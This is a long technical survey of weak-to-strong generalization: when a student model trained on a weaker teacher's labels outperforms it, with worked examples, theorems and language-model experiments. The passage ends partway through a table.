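In Somerstep and colleagues' 2025 comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, refinement beat plain training but fell short of an "oracle" student trained on GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o is more capable than the student, GPT-3.5-Turbo, so its answers may contain knowledge that no method could draw out of the student. The gap could therefore overstate how much of the student's own knowledge refinement fails to draw out.

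They also tried a rough version of their idealised method on the pirate task. They clustered GPT-4o-mini's own answers and trained it on the cluster closest to the teacher's labels. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas refinement didn't fully transfer the persona. The test favoured the method because they had set up the student's outputs as a mixture of a desirable persona and an undesirable one, so the target was certain to be among the student's concepts.

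### When the target is not among the concepts

With enough labels, the student described above settles on the single concept that best predicts the weak labels, even if none of its concepts is right. Suppose the student has only the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), and error is again squared distance.

| Truth | Teacher | Teacher's error | Concept chosen | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
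| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.41 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.41 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.13 | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.01 | (1, 0) | 0.32 | −0.31 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.61 | (0, 1) | 2 | −1.39 |

In the middle two rows, the truth is not one of the student's concepts. The student still gains in one row, because its nearest concept is closer to the truth than the teacher is, but it loses in the other. The student can therefore gain without having the truth among its concepts, but it can recover the truth perfectly by choosing a concept only if the truth is one of them.

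In the third row, the truth is a weighted average of the two concepts, which the 2024 paper's feasibility result allows. That result covers replacing the weak labels with the closest weighted average of the concepts' predictions. These averages form a convex class, so the misfit inequality applies and the replacement can't make the labels worse. This guarantee doesn't cover a student that must settle on one concept, because the two concepts alone, like the two endpoints in the section on convexity, don't form a convex class.

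### When the concepts agree on the queried inputs

If none of the labelled reviews are sarcastic, both concepts predict every label equally well, so the labels don't change the odds between them. In a result about prompts with wrong answers, *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) rules this out by assuming a minimum distance between the right concept and every other.

The student can still outperform the teacher. The two concepts agree on plain reviews, so relabelling removes the teacher's errors there whichever concept the student uses. On sarcastic reviews, the student's accuracy equals its starting weight on A, which is 50% here. If 10% of the test reviews are sarcastic, the student's overall accuracy is 95%, compared with 70% for a teacher that is equally accurate on both kinds. The failure matters most if sarcastic reviews are common in the test but absent from the labelled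 data.

### When the teacher's mistakes match a rival concept

In the last row of the table above, the teacher's vector is closer to the rival than to the target, so the student picks the rival and the error rises from 0.61 to 2. Replacing the labels with the nearest weighted average would have been safe, but would only have reduced the error to 0.605. Somerstep and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the teacher doesn't overlap with any rival at all, which is stricter than necessary. For concept vectors of equal length, as here, the student finds the right one if the teacher overlaps with it more than with any other.

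The teacher's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether this condition holds. Suppose a teacher labels 98% of plain reviews correctly but only 10% of sarcastic ones, because it usually goes by tone. If 10% of reviews are sarcastic, its accuracy is 89.2%. After ten sarcastic reviews, nine of them labelled by tone, the student's odds are 880 to 1 in favour of B, and further labels make it more certain. It ends up 90% accurate, a small gain, because it avoids the teacher's mistakes on plain reviews but gets every sarcastic review wrong. By contrast, the teacher that is right 70% of the time on both kinds leads the student to A and, given enough labels, to perfect accuracy.

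Somerstep and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They wanted a student to write about women more often in stories about male-dominated jobs, and its training labels were biographies of famous women with factual errors added. When they asked the student to infer the values behind these labels, it picked up "toxic values", because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements. They therefore had it improve each biography separately, without inferring anything from the set. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy score was 8.97 out of 10 before training, 7.80 after training on the corrupted biographies and 9.03 after training on the improved ones. The share of its stories about women rose from 71% to 100% with the corrupted biographies and to 96% with the improved ones. But a student that sees the teacher's answer may keep some of its mistakes. One improved biography restored an engineer's real profession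 but still credited her with helping to save the crew of a ship invented in the corrupted version.

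## Whether the target must be linearly decodable from the student's features

A student that already has the right concept can improve by applying it, but a neural network may store information in a form that its output layer can't use. The usual test is whether the target is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's features gives the target.

### Frozen features

Suppose the student trains only a linear head on frozen features. Its approximation error A is the smallest error that any such head can reach on the true target. Whichever head the training returns, its error is at least A, so

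gain ≤ teacher's error − A

The student can have a lower error than its teacher only if A, the smallest error that any linear head on the student's features can achieve, is below the teacher's error. The proof doesn't depend on the weak labels, the penalty or the stopping time, so this condition is necessary in every setting with frozen features and a linear head. It is also necessary for classification if A is defined as the smallest share of inputs that any head gets wrong.

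The condition can fail even when the features contain all the necessary information. In a hypothetical example, x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the truth is their product x₁x₂. The teacher is right on 90% of inputs, and its mistakes are independent of x₁ and x₂, depending instead on a part of the input that the student's features ignore. Each mistake has a squared error of 4, so the teacher's average squared error is 0.4.

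If the student's features are x₁ and x₂ and the target is their product, no linear head does better than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1. The two features together determine the product, but it is uncorrelated with each one separately. Thresholding a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ doesn't help much, since it gives the right sign on at most three of the four input combinations, or 75%.

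If x₁x₂ is one of the student's features, the student gives it a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The student's squared error is then 0.2² = 0.04, a tenth of the teacher's, and its predictions always have the right sign.

The target doesn't have to be exactly linearly decodable. Suppose the student's only feature is an imperfect copy of the product that also takes the values +1 and −1 and whose mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's. If c is the feature's correlation with the truth, then A = 1 − c² and the student's error is 1 − 0.96c².

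| Student's features | A | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Matches the product on 89% of inputs | 0.39 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Matches the product on 95% of inputs | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| The product itself | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The 89% row narrowly meets the condition, because 0.39 is below 0.4, but the student still does slightly worse than the teacher. The student's error includes some of the teacher's error as well as its own approximation error, as in Li and Cai's formula.

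### Features that change during training

If training changes the student's features, the same argument applies to its final features. A network with a linear last layer outputs a weighted sum of them, so it can't beat the teacher unless some weighted sum of them predicts the target with less error than the teacher. Its starting features may be useless. In the product example, two ReLU units that compute |x₁ + x₂| are enough, because x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1. A student that starts with only x₁ and x₂ could learn those units, much as the ReLU student of Oh and colleagues learns hard signals from weak labels.

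Such a student's improvement depends on whether training on weak labels leads it to the right features. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens only after pre-training, which it calls the essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong gain.

### A random start against a warm start

The setting is a *single-index model*, in which the answer depends on the input along only one direction, y = f(v·x). The teacher and the student each have the form f(w·x) with the correct f, so each can be wrong only about its direction w. The *overlap* of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

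The function f is hard in the sense that it has no overall linear or quadratic trend. For example, f(z) = z³ − 3z has an average slope of zero when z is normally distributed. When all input directions have equal variance, training pulls the student toward the true direction with a strength proportional to the square of their overlap. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.01, so the pull is 2,500 times weaker than at an overlap of 0.5.

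*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier result that gradient descent needs on the order of d² examples to learn such a function in d input dimensions if it sees each example once. Yao and colleagues give the student only a fixed multiple of d examples. They adapt a theorem from *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025) to show that a randomly initialized student ends up no closer to the true direction than it began, even when it trains on true labels. They assume the teacher's overlap with the true direction doesn't shrink as d grows, so the student does worse than the teacher. A teacher trained the same way from a random start would also have failed.

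In this model, pre-training works as follows:

1. The inputs vary more along one direction than along any other.
2. Principal component analysis finds that direction from unlabelled inputs, provided the extra variance is large enough.
3. The student starts at that direction or its opposite, whichever fits the weak labels better, and then trains on the weak labels.

Yao and colleagues prove that there is a region around the true direction, whose size doesn't shrink as d grows, where training on weak labels moves the student toward that direction until the teacher's bias cancels the effect. A student that starts in this region stays there with high probability. For three example functions, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the true direction, so the theorem requires pre-training to find that direction almost exactly.

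Based on a simulation with f(z) = 2tanh³(z), they report that the real region is much wider, about 50 degrees. But this function never decreases, so it has a linear trend and isn't hard by their definition. So the simulation doesn't show how wide the region is for hard functions.

### Where the gain comes from

The main theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth, not its gain. Let μ be the strength of the pull toward the truth, and let φ be the largest difference between the training gradients on weak and true labels. On average, the student's squared distance from the truth is at most a weighted average of its value at the edge of the region and a long-run value that includes 2φ²/μ².

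If the teacher's direction lies inside the region, this bound is too loose to prove a gain. The gradient on weak labels is zero at the teacher's direction, so φ is at least as large as the gradient on true labels there. That gradient is at least μ times the teacher's distance from the truth, so the bound is at least twice the teacher's squared distance.

If the teacher's direction lies outside the region, the student ends up closer to the truth than the teacher. But it was already closer at the start, when it had used the weak labels only to choose between two opposite directions.

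The simulations suggest that weak labels contribute more than the theorem shows. In one experiment, students that started with an overlap of 0.7 or more quickly beat the teacher, then slowly lost their advantage with further training. In another, a student that started worse than its teacher overtook it when the learning rate was neither too small nor too large.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher's overlap with the truth is 0.65, the student's initial error is unrelated to the teacher's, and training rotates the student from its starting direction to the teacher's by the shortest path.

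| Student's overlap at the start | Best overlap on the way | Overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Partway through training, the student's direction is a mixture of its starting direction and the teacher's. Their mistakes are unrelated and partly cancel, while their correct parts add up. A student whose starting direction overlaps with the target at all can therefore outperform its teacher if training stops at the right point, even if it starts out worse. Without that overlap, the student has nothing correct to add and can at best match the teacher.

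This also answers a possible objection to the failure from a random start. That failure depends on seeing each example only once. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), a ReLU network trained on a similarly hard target learned nothing useful even from on the order of d² examples when it saw each one once, but the same network reached a low error from roughly d examples when it reused them. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that, with suitable settings, reusing data reduces the number of examples needed to about d, up to logarithmic factors, for any polynomial target.

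Both results are for training on true labels, though. In the single-index model, weak labels depend only on the teacher's direction, so a randomly initialized student that reuses its data would learn that direction and copy the teacher, unless the uneven variance of the inputs led it to a different one. Reusing data can therefore replace a warm start for learning the task, but not for improving on the teacher.

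### Why untrained random features can still gain

Medvedev and colleagues prove that a student with random, untrained features can beat its teacher. This seems to contradict the claim that pre-training is essential, but the two settings differ in several ways.

| | Random-feature student | Randomly started single-index student |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Output weights on fixed features | One direction |
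| Weak labels | Unlimited | A fixed multiple of d, each seen once |
| Target | Smooth, and nearly a weighted sum of the student's features | A hard function along an unknown direction |
| Teacher's mistake | Mostly in patterns that the student learns slowly | The right function along the wrong direction |

Unlimited labels explain why the random-feature student can learn the target, but its improvement over the teacher depends on the kind of mistake the teacher makes. The student learns smooth functions first, so early stopping lets it keep the smooth target and leave out most of the teacher's mistakes. In the single-index model, the teacher's mistake has the same shape as the target but points in a different direction, and a randomly initialized student has no bias toward the correct direction.

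A wide random layer also makes a sufficiently simple target linearly decodable without pre-training. A well-matched architecture can therefore provide useful features and a useful preference among functions, as pre-training can. In the single-index setting, gain requires some source of information about the target's direction, but pre-training is replaceable in general.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other papers prove weak-to-strong gain without pre-training. They limit their claim to language models, where they expect a randomly initialised student to get stuck. Their theorem can't establish this, because it covers only a student with a single unit and a version of pre-training that finds a single direction.

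### Eliciting one feature and preserving the others

Pre-training may give the student less than a nearly correct direction. In Awano and Suzuki's setting, it gives only a subspace that contains the target direction. The target is a reward, a score for how good an answer is, and it is the sum of contributions from K tasks, each depending on one direction. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of units for each task, while the teacher has learned only one of the tasks.

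The student's starting features aren't enough if, for example, the target has degree 4 with no lower-degree part and its direction lies in a 100-dimensional subspace. A unit that computes the same function along a random direction in the subspace has an overlap of about 0.1 with the target direction. Its output has a correlation of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 with the target, so a linear head on a few dozen such units is almost useless. If training raises the overlap to 0.95, the correlation rises to 0.81 and one unit has an approximation error of 0.34. At an overlap of 0.99, the error falls to 0.08. The target therefore becomes nearly linearly decodable during weak-to-strong training, although it wasn't before.

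Awano and Suzuki's procedure makes this possible in two ways:

- **The choice of inputs.** The student generates its own inputs, which lie mostly in the target task's subspace, and the teacher scores them.
- **A transformation of the labels.** The procedure clips each score z and replaces it with z·eᶻ. For the degree-4 target, ordinary labels pull a unit toward the target direction with a strength proportional to the cube of its overlap, or 0.001 at the start. With the transformed labels the pull is proportional to the overlap itself, or 0.1.

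The student also keeps the features it learned for other tasks, provided those tasks' units overlap little with the target's subspace and those tasks have enough units relative to their weight in the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on true labels, with inputs spread evenly over all dimensions, can destroy these features. If a related task's unit starts with more overlap with the target direction than the target's own units have, it moves to that direction first and loses its original one.

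Awano and Suzuki simulated two tasks whose directions had an overlap of 0.3, using 1,024 input dimensions and 128-dimensional subspaces. After 10,000 weak-to-strong steps, the target units that started with enough overlap and had output signs that allowed them to learn reached an overlap of about 0.95 with the target direction. The other task's units kept an overlap of about 1.0 with their own direction. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the target units still hadn't converged after 20 million steps, and the other task's units had reached an overlap of about 0.8 with the wrong direction.

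The comparison changed the inputs and the transformation as well as the labels, so it doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones. Nothing in the proof suggests that true labels would do worse with the same inputs and transformation.

The theorem guarantees only that the student roughly matches the teacher's precision on the target task, so Awano and Suzuki's claim that the student surpasses its teacher depends on the features it retains for other tasks. But they analyse only the first layer. They point out that fitting the output layer to the weak labels would drive the other tasks' output weights to zero, because the labels contain no signal about those tasks. They suggest that penalising movement away from the starting weights might prevent this.

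### Decodable from the student, missing from the labels

Moniri and Hassani's setting has a similar gap between features and predictions. Their target is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, each a function of its own direction. Only the easy part has a linear trend. They compare this to conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the vocabulary and grammar are easy but specific to the task, while logical reasoning is hard but carries over from other tasks.

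The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels, using a number of examples proportional to the input dimension. Its first layer aligns with the easy direction, and its alignment with the hard one tends to zero. The pre-trained student already has the hard direction and learns the easy one from the teacher's labels. Moniri and Hassani keep the output weights fixed and measure only alignment, so they don't calculate how much more accurate the student becomes.

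Alignment may not be enough. Suppose the target is E + H, where E and H are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 0.5. The teacher has learned E perfectly but has learned none of H, so its error is 0.5. The student has both E and H as features, so the target is exactly decodable and A is zero.

| How the student sets its output weights | Student's function | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
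| Fits both weights to unlimited weak labels | E | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learns the weight on E, keeps a weight of 1 on H from pre-training | E + H | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learns the weight on E, keeps a weight of −1 on H from pre-training | E − H | 2 | −1.5 |

Even when the target is exactly linearly decodable from the student's features, the student can fail to improve on its teacher. If the student refits its whole output layer to the weak labels, it copies the teacher. Keeping part of the old output layer helps only if pre-training gave that part roughly the right weights.

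### Probes on language-model checkpoints

Yao and colleagues also tested how pre-training affects gain in real language models. The students were 154 checkpoints from the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, both openly released models. The teachers were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The tasks were to judge which of two responses was more helpful, or more harmless. For each student, they trained a linear head on frozen features with 4,000 weakly labelled examples.

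The early checkpoints (roughly the first 15 on Pythia) did worse than the teacher. Accuracy then rose past the teacher's and levelled off with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, but the same pattern would appear if the features' approximation error fell gradually and crossed the teacher's error.

To measure decodability, they trained *linear probes*, linear classifiers that predict the true label from a model's internal activations. They compared the accuracy of the last layer's probe with the student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. They also used the checkpoint's ordinary evaluation loss as an alternative predictor. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each predictor accounts for.

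| Student and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe predicts better than the loss in three of the four cases, and about as well in the fourth. Yao and colleagues conclude that, in practice, gain requires the target to be linearly decodable from the student's features. However, the student and the probe are both linear classifiers on the same frozen network, one trained on weak labels and the other on true ones. The probe's error is therefore an estimate of A, and the design itself produces some correlation with the student's accuracy. A sharper test would fine-tune the whole network, so that a student with a poor probe score could develop the missing features.

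Yao and colleagues suggest that developers could use probes to estimate whether weak-to-strong training will work before running it. The probes would rule out students whose features are too poor, but a good probe score wouldn't guarantee a gain, as the example with E and H shows. The probes also need true labels, which developers lack on the tasks where they would most want weak-to-strong training.

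## Tests of the assumptions on language models

Across the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, probe accuracy rose along with the student's accuracy. But a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one in everything it learned in between, so the correlation can't show that gain depends on what the probe measures. Most tests of the theorems on language models have the same problem, because they measure a condition on existing models and find that it correlates with gain.

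### What a test of necessity needs

To test whether weak-to-strong improvement depends on a condition, an experimenter has to break that condition and keep everything else the same. For example, if the condition is that the student can't easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes, the experimenter would make those mistakes easy to reproduce.

1. Fix the student, the inputs, the number of weak labels and the training recipe.
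2. Make several sets of weak labels that are all, say, 80% accurate but differ in how easily the student could learn the mistakes.
3. Check that they do differ, for example by training a classifier on the student's features to predict which labels are wrong.
4. Train the student several times on each set and score it on true labels.
5. Wherever the gain disappears, try again with another loss or stopping time.

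If the gain remains, the condition isn't necessary in that setting. If the gain disappears, the condition can't be removed from that recipe, and step 5 is to look for another recipe that works without it.

The test also needs many graded questions. If student and teacher disagree on 15% of 1,000 test questions, the standard error of the gain is about 1.2 percentage points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. With 6,000 questions, it falls to 0.5 points. Steps 2 to 4 all use true labels, so the test only works on tasks that people can already grade.

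### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues ran the closest thing to such a test in 2023. They recorded the internal features of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The teachers were linear classifiers that used only the first k features, and the student used all of them, so it could represent every teacher exactly. They trained the teachers on 10,000 questions and the student on the teachers' labels for another 13,000.

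The student hardly improved on these teachers, and it agreed with them far more often than they were right. Burns and colleagues then replaced the teachers' labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the teachers' accuracy. The student trained on these was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student removed the random mistakes but kept the teacher's own, ending up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips. Li and Cai's theory predicts this result, because it divides the teacher's error into a part the student filters out and a part it inherits.

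The comparison holds the inputs, the student and the label accuracy fixed, as a test of necessity should. But it covers only linear classifiers trained on fixed features, where the theory already predicts the outcome, and its label errors are random flips rather than a weaker model's mistakes.

A second experiment used several datasets and six kinds of weak labels, all with the same error rate:

- the predictions of a real weak model
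- true labels, flipped at random
- true labels, flipped on the longest prompts
- true labels, flipped on the shortest prompts
- true labels, flipped where the ceiling model (the student trained on true labels) is least confident
- true labels, flipped where the ceiling model is most confidently correct

The share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closed varied widely between ways of flipping the labels. Teacher accuracy therefore doesn't determine the gain in language models either. The condition that made the difference is harder to identify, because each way of flipping changes several conditions at once. For example, flipping the labels of the longest prompts makes the mistakes easy to learn, because prompt length predicts them. It also keeps similar examples from correcting the mistakes, because a mislabelled long prompt is then surrounded by other mislabelled long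 prompts.

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the real weak labels but added a sentence to every prompt that gave the teacher's answer and asked for the student's own. The student could then copy the teacher by reading the prompt.

| Training | Share of the gap closed, original prompts | Share of the gap closed, verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
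| Fine-tuning with a confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Putting the teacher's verdict in the prompt made the teacher easy to copy without changing the teacher, the labels or the student. The gain from ordinary fine-tuning then nearly vanished, averaging 0.046 with a spread of 0.108, so ordinary fine-tuning had relied on the teacher being hard to copy. Such a teacher may still not be strictly required for improvement, because the spread is wide relative to the average and the *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels, did produce a gain on several tasks.

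Burns and colleagues ran this experiment because they expected future strong models to copy their supervisors' mistakes more easily. The strong models they tested may have had no features for predicting a small model's mistakes, but a superhuman model trained on human text would probably have good features for predicting human mistakes.

### Copying during training

Burns and colleagues found that language models also pick up their teacher's mistakes as they train, sometimes before the student has gone through its training data once. Accuracy usually rose throughout training when the student was only a little larger than its teacher, but often rose and then fell when the student was much larger.

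To see how much training to the end hurt the student, they scored it on true labels during training and kept its best version. On ChatGPT preference data, where the model predicts which of several responses people prefer, this closed about 5 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. On the 22 language benchmarks it closed 15 points more. Stopping when the score on held-out weak labels was best gave only a third of that improvement, as the early-stopping theory would suggest. But students trained to the end still outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, so the gain didn't require a well-chosen stopping time. The training was short, though, and Busbridge and colleagues, who trained language models from scratch on far more data, saw the student's advantage disappear.

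The student also copied some kinds of mistakes faster than others. It overfitted much faster to mistakes on the longest prompts than to a real weak model's mistakes. When the mistakes were random label flips, its accuracy often improved throughout training.

Larger students agreed less with the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though both trained on the same labels without early stopping. This doesn't fit a simple reading of the copying argument, in which a bigger function class makes copying easier. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. What a student can learn quickly from its starting point may therefore matter more than what it can represent.

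Open models give broadly similar results. EleutherAI's Llama student outperformed its teacher wherever there was room for improvement, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found an average gain over 180 training runs. Their teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and their students 7 to 9 billion. The teachers averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students 82.5% and the students trained on true labels 86.3%, so weak labels closed about 46% of the average gap. The study used the confidence-weighted objective rather than plain fine-tuning.

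Results on preference data are less encouraging. Burns and colleagues usually closed only about 10% of the gap between weak and strong performance on ChatGPT's preference data. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left a public Anthropic preference dataset out of their tests because no model seemed to do better than guessing on it in the results that OpenAI published with its code.

### Weak labels in the prompt

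The latent-concept theory predicts that a strong model can infer the task from a few imperfect examples. Burns and colleagues tested something close to this on seven language tasks by putting five weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt, with no fine-tuning. For the largest students, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss worked better still. Five true labels worked better than five weak ones, so the students didn't fully correct for the teacher's mistakes.

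The result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test its main assumption, that the right concept is already in the student. The largest models were also good at these tasks without any examples. A proper test would need to compare two versions of the same model, one pre-trained without the task and one with it.

### Misfit on essays, reviews and exam questions

The misfit inequality has had more tests on language than most of the theorems. Charikar and colleagues used two regression tasks. In the first, models score English learners' essays from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as grammar and cohesion. The student is a standard BERT model with 110 million parameters, and the teachers are smaller BERT models. In the second, models score French reviews of public services from 0 to 4. The student is a French model with 335 million parameters, and the teachers are eight other French models.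 They trained only linear heads on frozen features. The plots of gain against misfit largely followed the same trend as on the synthetic and molecular data.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju used four classification datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity. The teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model and the students were the three larger ones. They too froze the features and trained only a weighted average of 100 logistic heads, with the reverse KL loss. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. From the smallest student to the largest, the misfit rose and the test loss fell on all four datasets. Accuracy never fell with student size on any dataset except BoolQ. But the inequality failed on these data, where realizability doesn't hold.

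These experiments don't test convexity, because linear heads always form a convex set. With a linear head, the gain differs from the misfit only if the part of the truth that the student can't represent is correlated with the part of the teacher that it discarded. A plot in which gain and misfit match shows that this correlation is small. With one teacher and three students per dataset, Mulgund and Pabbaraju also couldn't separate the effect of misfit from that of better features, since a larger GPT-2 has both.

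Ordinary fine-tuning is a more telling case, because it doesn't guarantee convexity. The students that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned still gained. With the weights frozen and only linear heads trained, the trends looked similar on some of the same tasks, but fine-tuning gave better results. This is good evidence that gain in language models doesn't need an exactly convex class. It is weaker evidence that gain doesn't need approximate convexity, since a fine-tuned network may behave much like a linear model, as Dong and colleagues argue.

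### Predicting the student's error from features

Xue and colleagues derived a number that predicts how well a student will do without using any labels for the task. For a given set of inputs, let P_T be the matrix that turns a list of labels into the predictions that a penalised linear head on the teacher's features would make for them. Let P_S be the same for the student's features, and y the true labels. The teacher predicts P_T y, so a student trained on its predictions outputs P_S P_T y. Trained on true labels, the student would output P_S y. The difference is

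P_S (I − P_T) y

where I is the identity matrix. This is the part of the truth that the teacher misses and the student could have learned. The prediction uses the largest factor by which P_S(I − P_T) can stretch any list of labels, so it doesn't depend on y. It is close to 0 if the teacher misses nothing that the student could learn, and close to 1 if the teacher misses something that the student could learn in full.

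Two experiments tested this on language models. In the first, the student was a linear classifier on NV-Embed-v2, a model that turns text into vectors, and 22 other such models served as teachers on two sets of ethics questions. In the second, the student was Qwen-7B, with all its weights fine-tuned on labels from 28 smaller language models, using SciQ, Amazon Polarity and Cosmos QA. In both experiments, the metric had a strong rank correlation with the student's error. On Cosmos QA, among teachers with up to 8,000 activation dimensions, the metric still tracked the student's error, but the number of dimensions did not.

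The second result is more surprising because fine-tuning changes the features that the formula treats as fixed. Xue and colleagues therefore had to choose what to count as features, and they used activations from all layers after features from the last layer gave worse predictions. This is a reasonable heuristic, but they chose it using the same data that they then presented as evidence for it.

The number also predicts the student's error, not its gain. Without a penalty, a teacher identical to the student gets the best possible score, 0, but its student gains nothing. Better teachers probably miss less of what the student could learn, so part of the correlation may come from teacher accuracy, which the comparison doesn't hold fixed. This isn't a problem for a developer choosing among 28 teachers, but it means the experiments don't test the other kind of feature difference, in which the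 student lacks directions that carry the teacher's noise.

### Models that make different mistakes

Goel and colleagues measured difference by behaviour instead of features. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities and not only their top answers.)

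"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" measured the similarity between each teacher and its student before weak-to-strong training, for 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students improved more when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. An advantage of this measure over misfit is that it can be computed before the student is trained.

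Most of this correlation, however, may reflect the students' starting accuracy. Improvement appears to be measured from the student's own starting accuracy, as in the paper's table of results, and not from the teacher's accuracy. If every student copied a teacher that is 80% accurate, a student that started at 60% would improve by 20 points and one that started at 78% would improve by 2. The first student would also disagree with the teacher more at the start, so dissimilarity would predict improvement even though no student outperformed its teacher.

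When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but similarity then accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They say they haven't established causation, which would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable. They call this an open problem. The equal-accuracy labels in the 2023 experiments avoid it by changing the teacher's mistakes directly, but the resulting teacher is artificial.

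They also asked where the student's correct answers come from. When the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. When the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of this could be chance, because on a question with two answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong ceiling model must be right. If teachers pass on knowledge, though, the ceiling in these experiments is too low. A student that combined both models' correct answers would average 89.2% instead of 86.3%.

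Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. Dissimilar teachers may therefore become harder to find as models become more capable.

### Training that no longer uses all the weak labels

In the theorems, the student fits all of the teacher's labels, but some recent methods intervene before the student is trained. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a weak label is correct. They train it on a dataset with true labels, apply it to a different dataset without them, and keep only the weak labels that the network rates highest.

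For multiple-choice questions, they trained the filter on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and applied it to five other sets of questions. About 98% of the labels the filter kept from Qwen3-0.6B were correct, though that model answers only 52.6% of the test questions correctly. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on those five sets.

| Teacher | Student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
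|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Across eight pairs of models, training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels in five and better in one.

Several assumptions of the theorems don't describe this method. The student no longer learns from the teacher's labels alone, because the filter carries information from true labels on another dataset. The two-worlds argument therefore doesn't apply, provided that signs of a correct answer look the same in both datasets. These signs seem to carry over between sets of multiple-choice questions, but the filter gets worse when the task format changes, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. Filtering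 also changes which inputs the student sees, which violates the misfit inequality's assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. And if 98% of the labels are correct, the student has few errors to correct.

The gain over the teacher is a poor measure of success here, because Qwen3-14B was 26.8 points more accurate than its teacher before it had seen any weak labels. Improvement over the student's own starting point, the standard Somerstep and colleagues use, is more useful.

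The rows in which a model teaches itself test whether the student has to be stronger than the teacher. Both models improved by about 6 points after training on a random sample of their own labels. Greater capacity or different initial features can't explain these gains, because teacher and student started with the same weights. The models may mostly have learned to answer in the expected format, since training on true labels instead added less than 3 more points.

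For mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The student writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones with higher reward more likely. If the reward depends on matching the teacher's final answer, as seems likely, a wrong weak label often has no effect, because all the solutions get the same reward when none of them reaches that wrong answer. The student would then pick up mainly the mistakes it was already inclined to make.

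This might explain why the choice among three teachers mattered so little for the student Qwen3-8B, which started at 18.9% on hard competition problems.

| Teacher's accuracy | Student, unfiltered weak labels | Student, trusted weak labels | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
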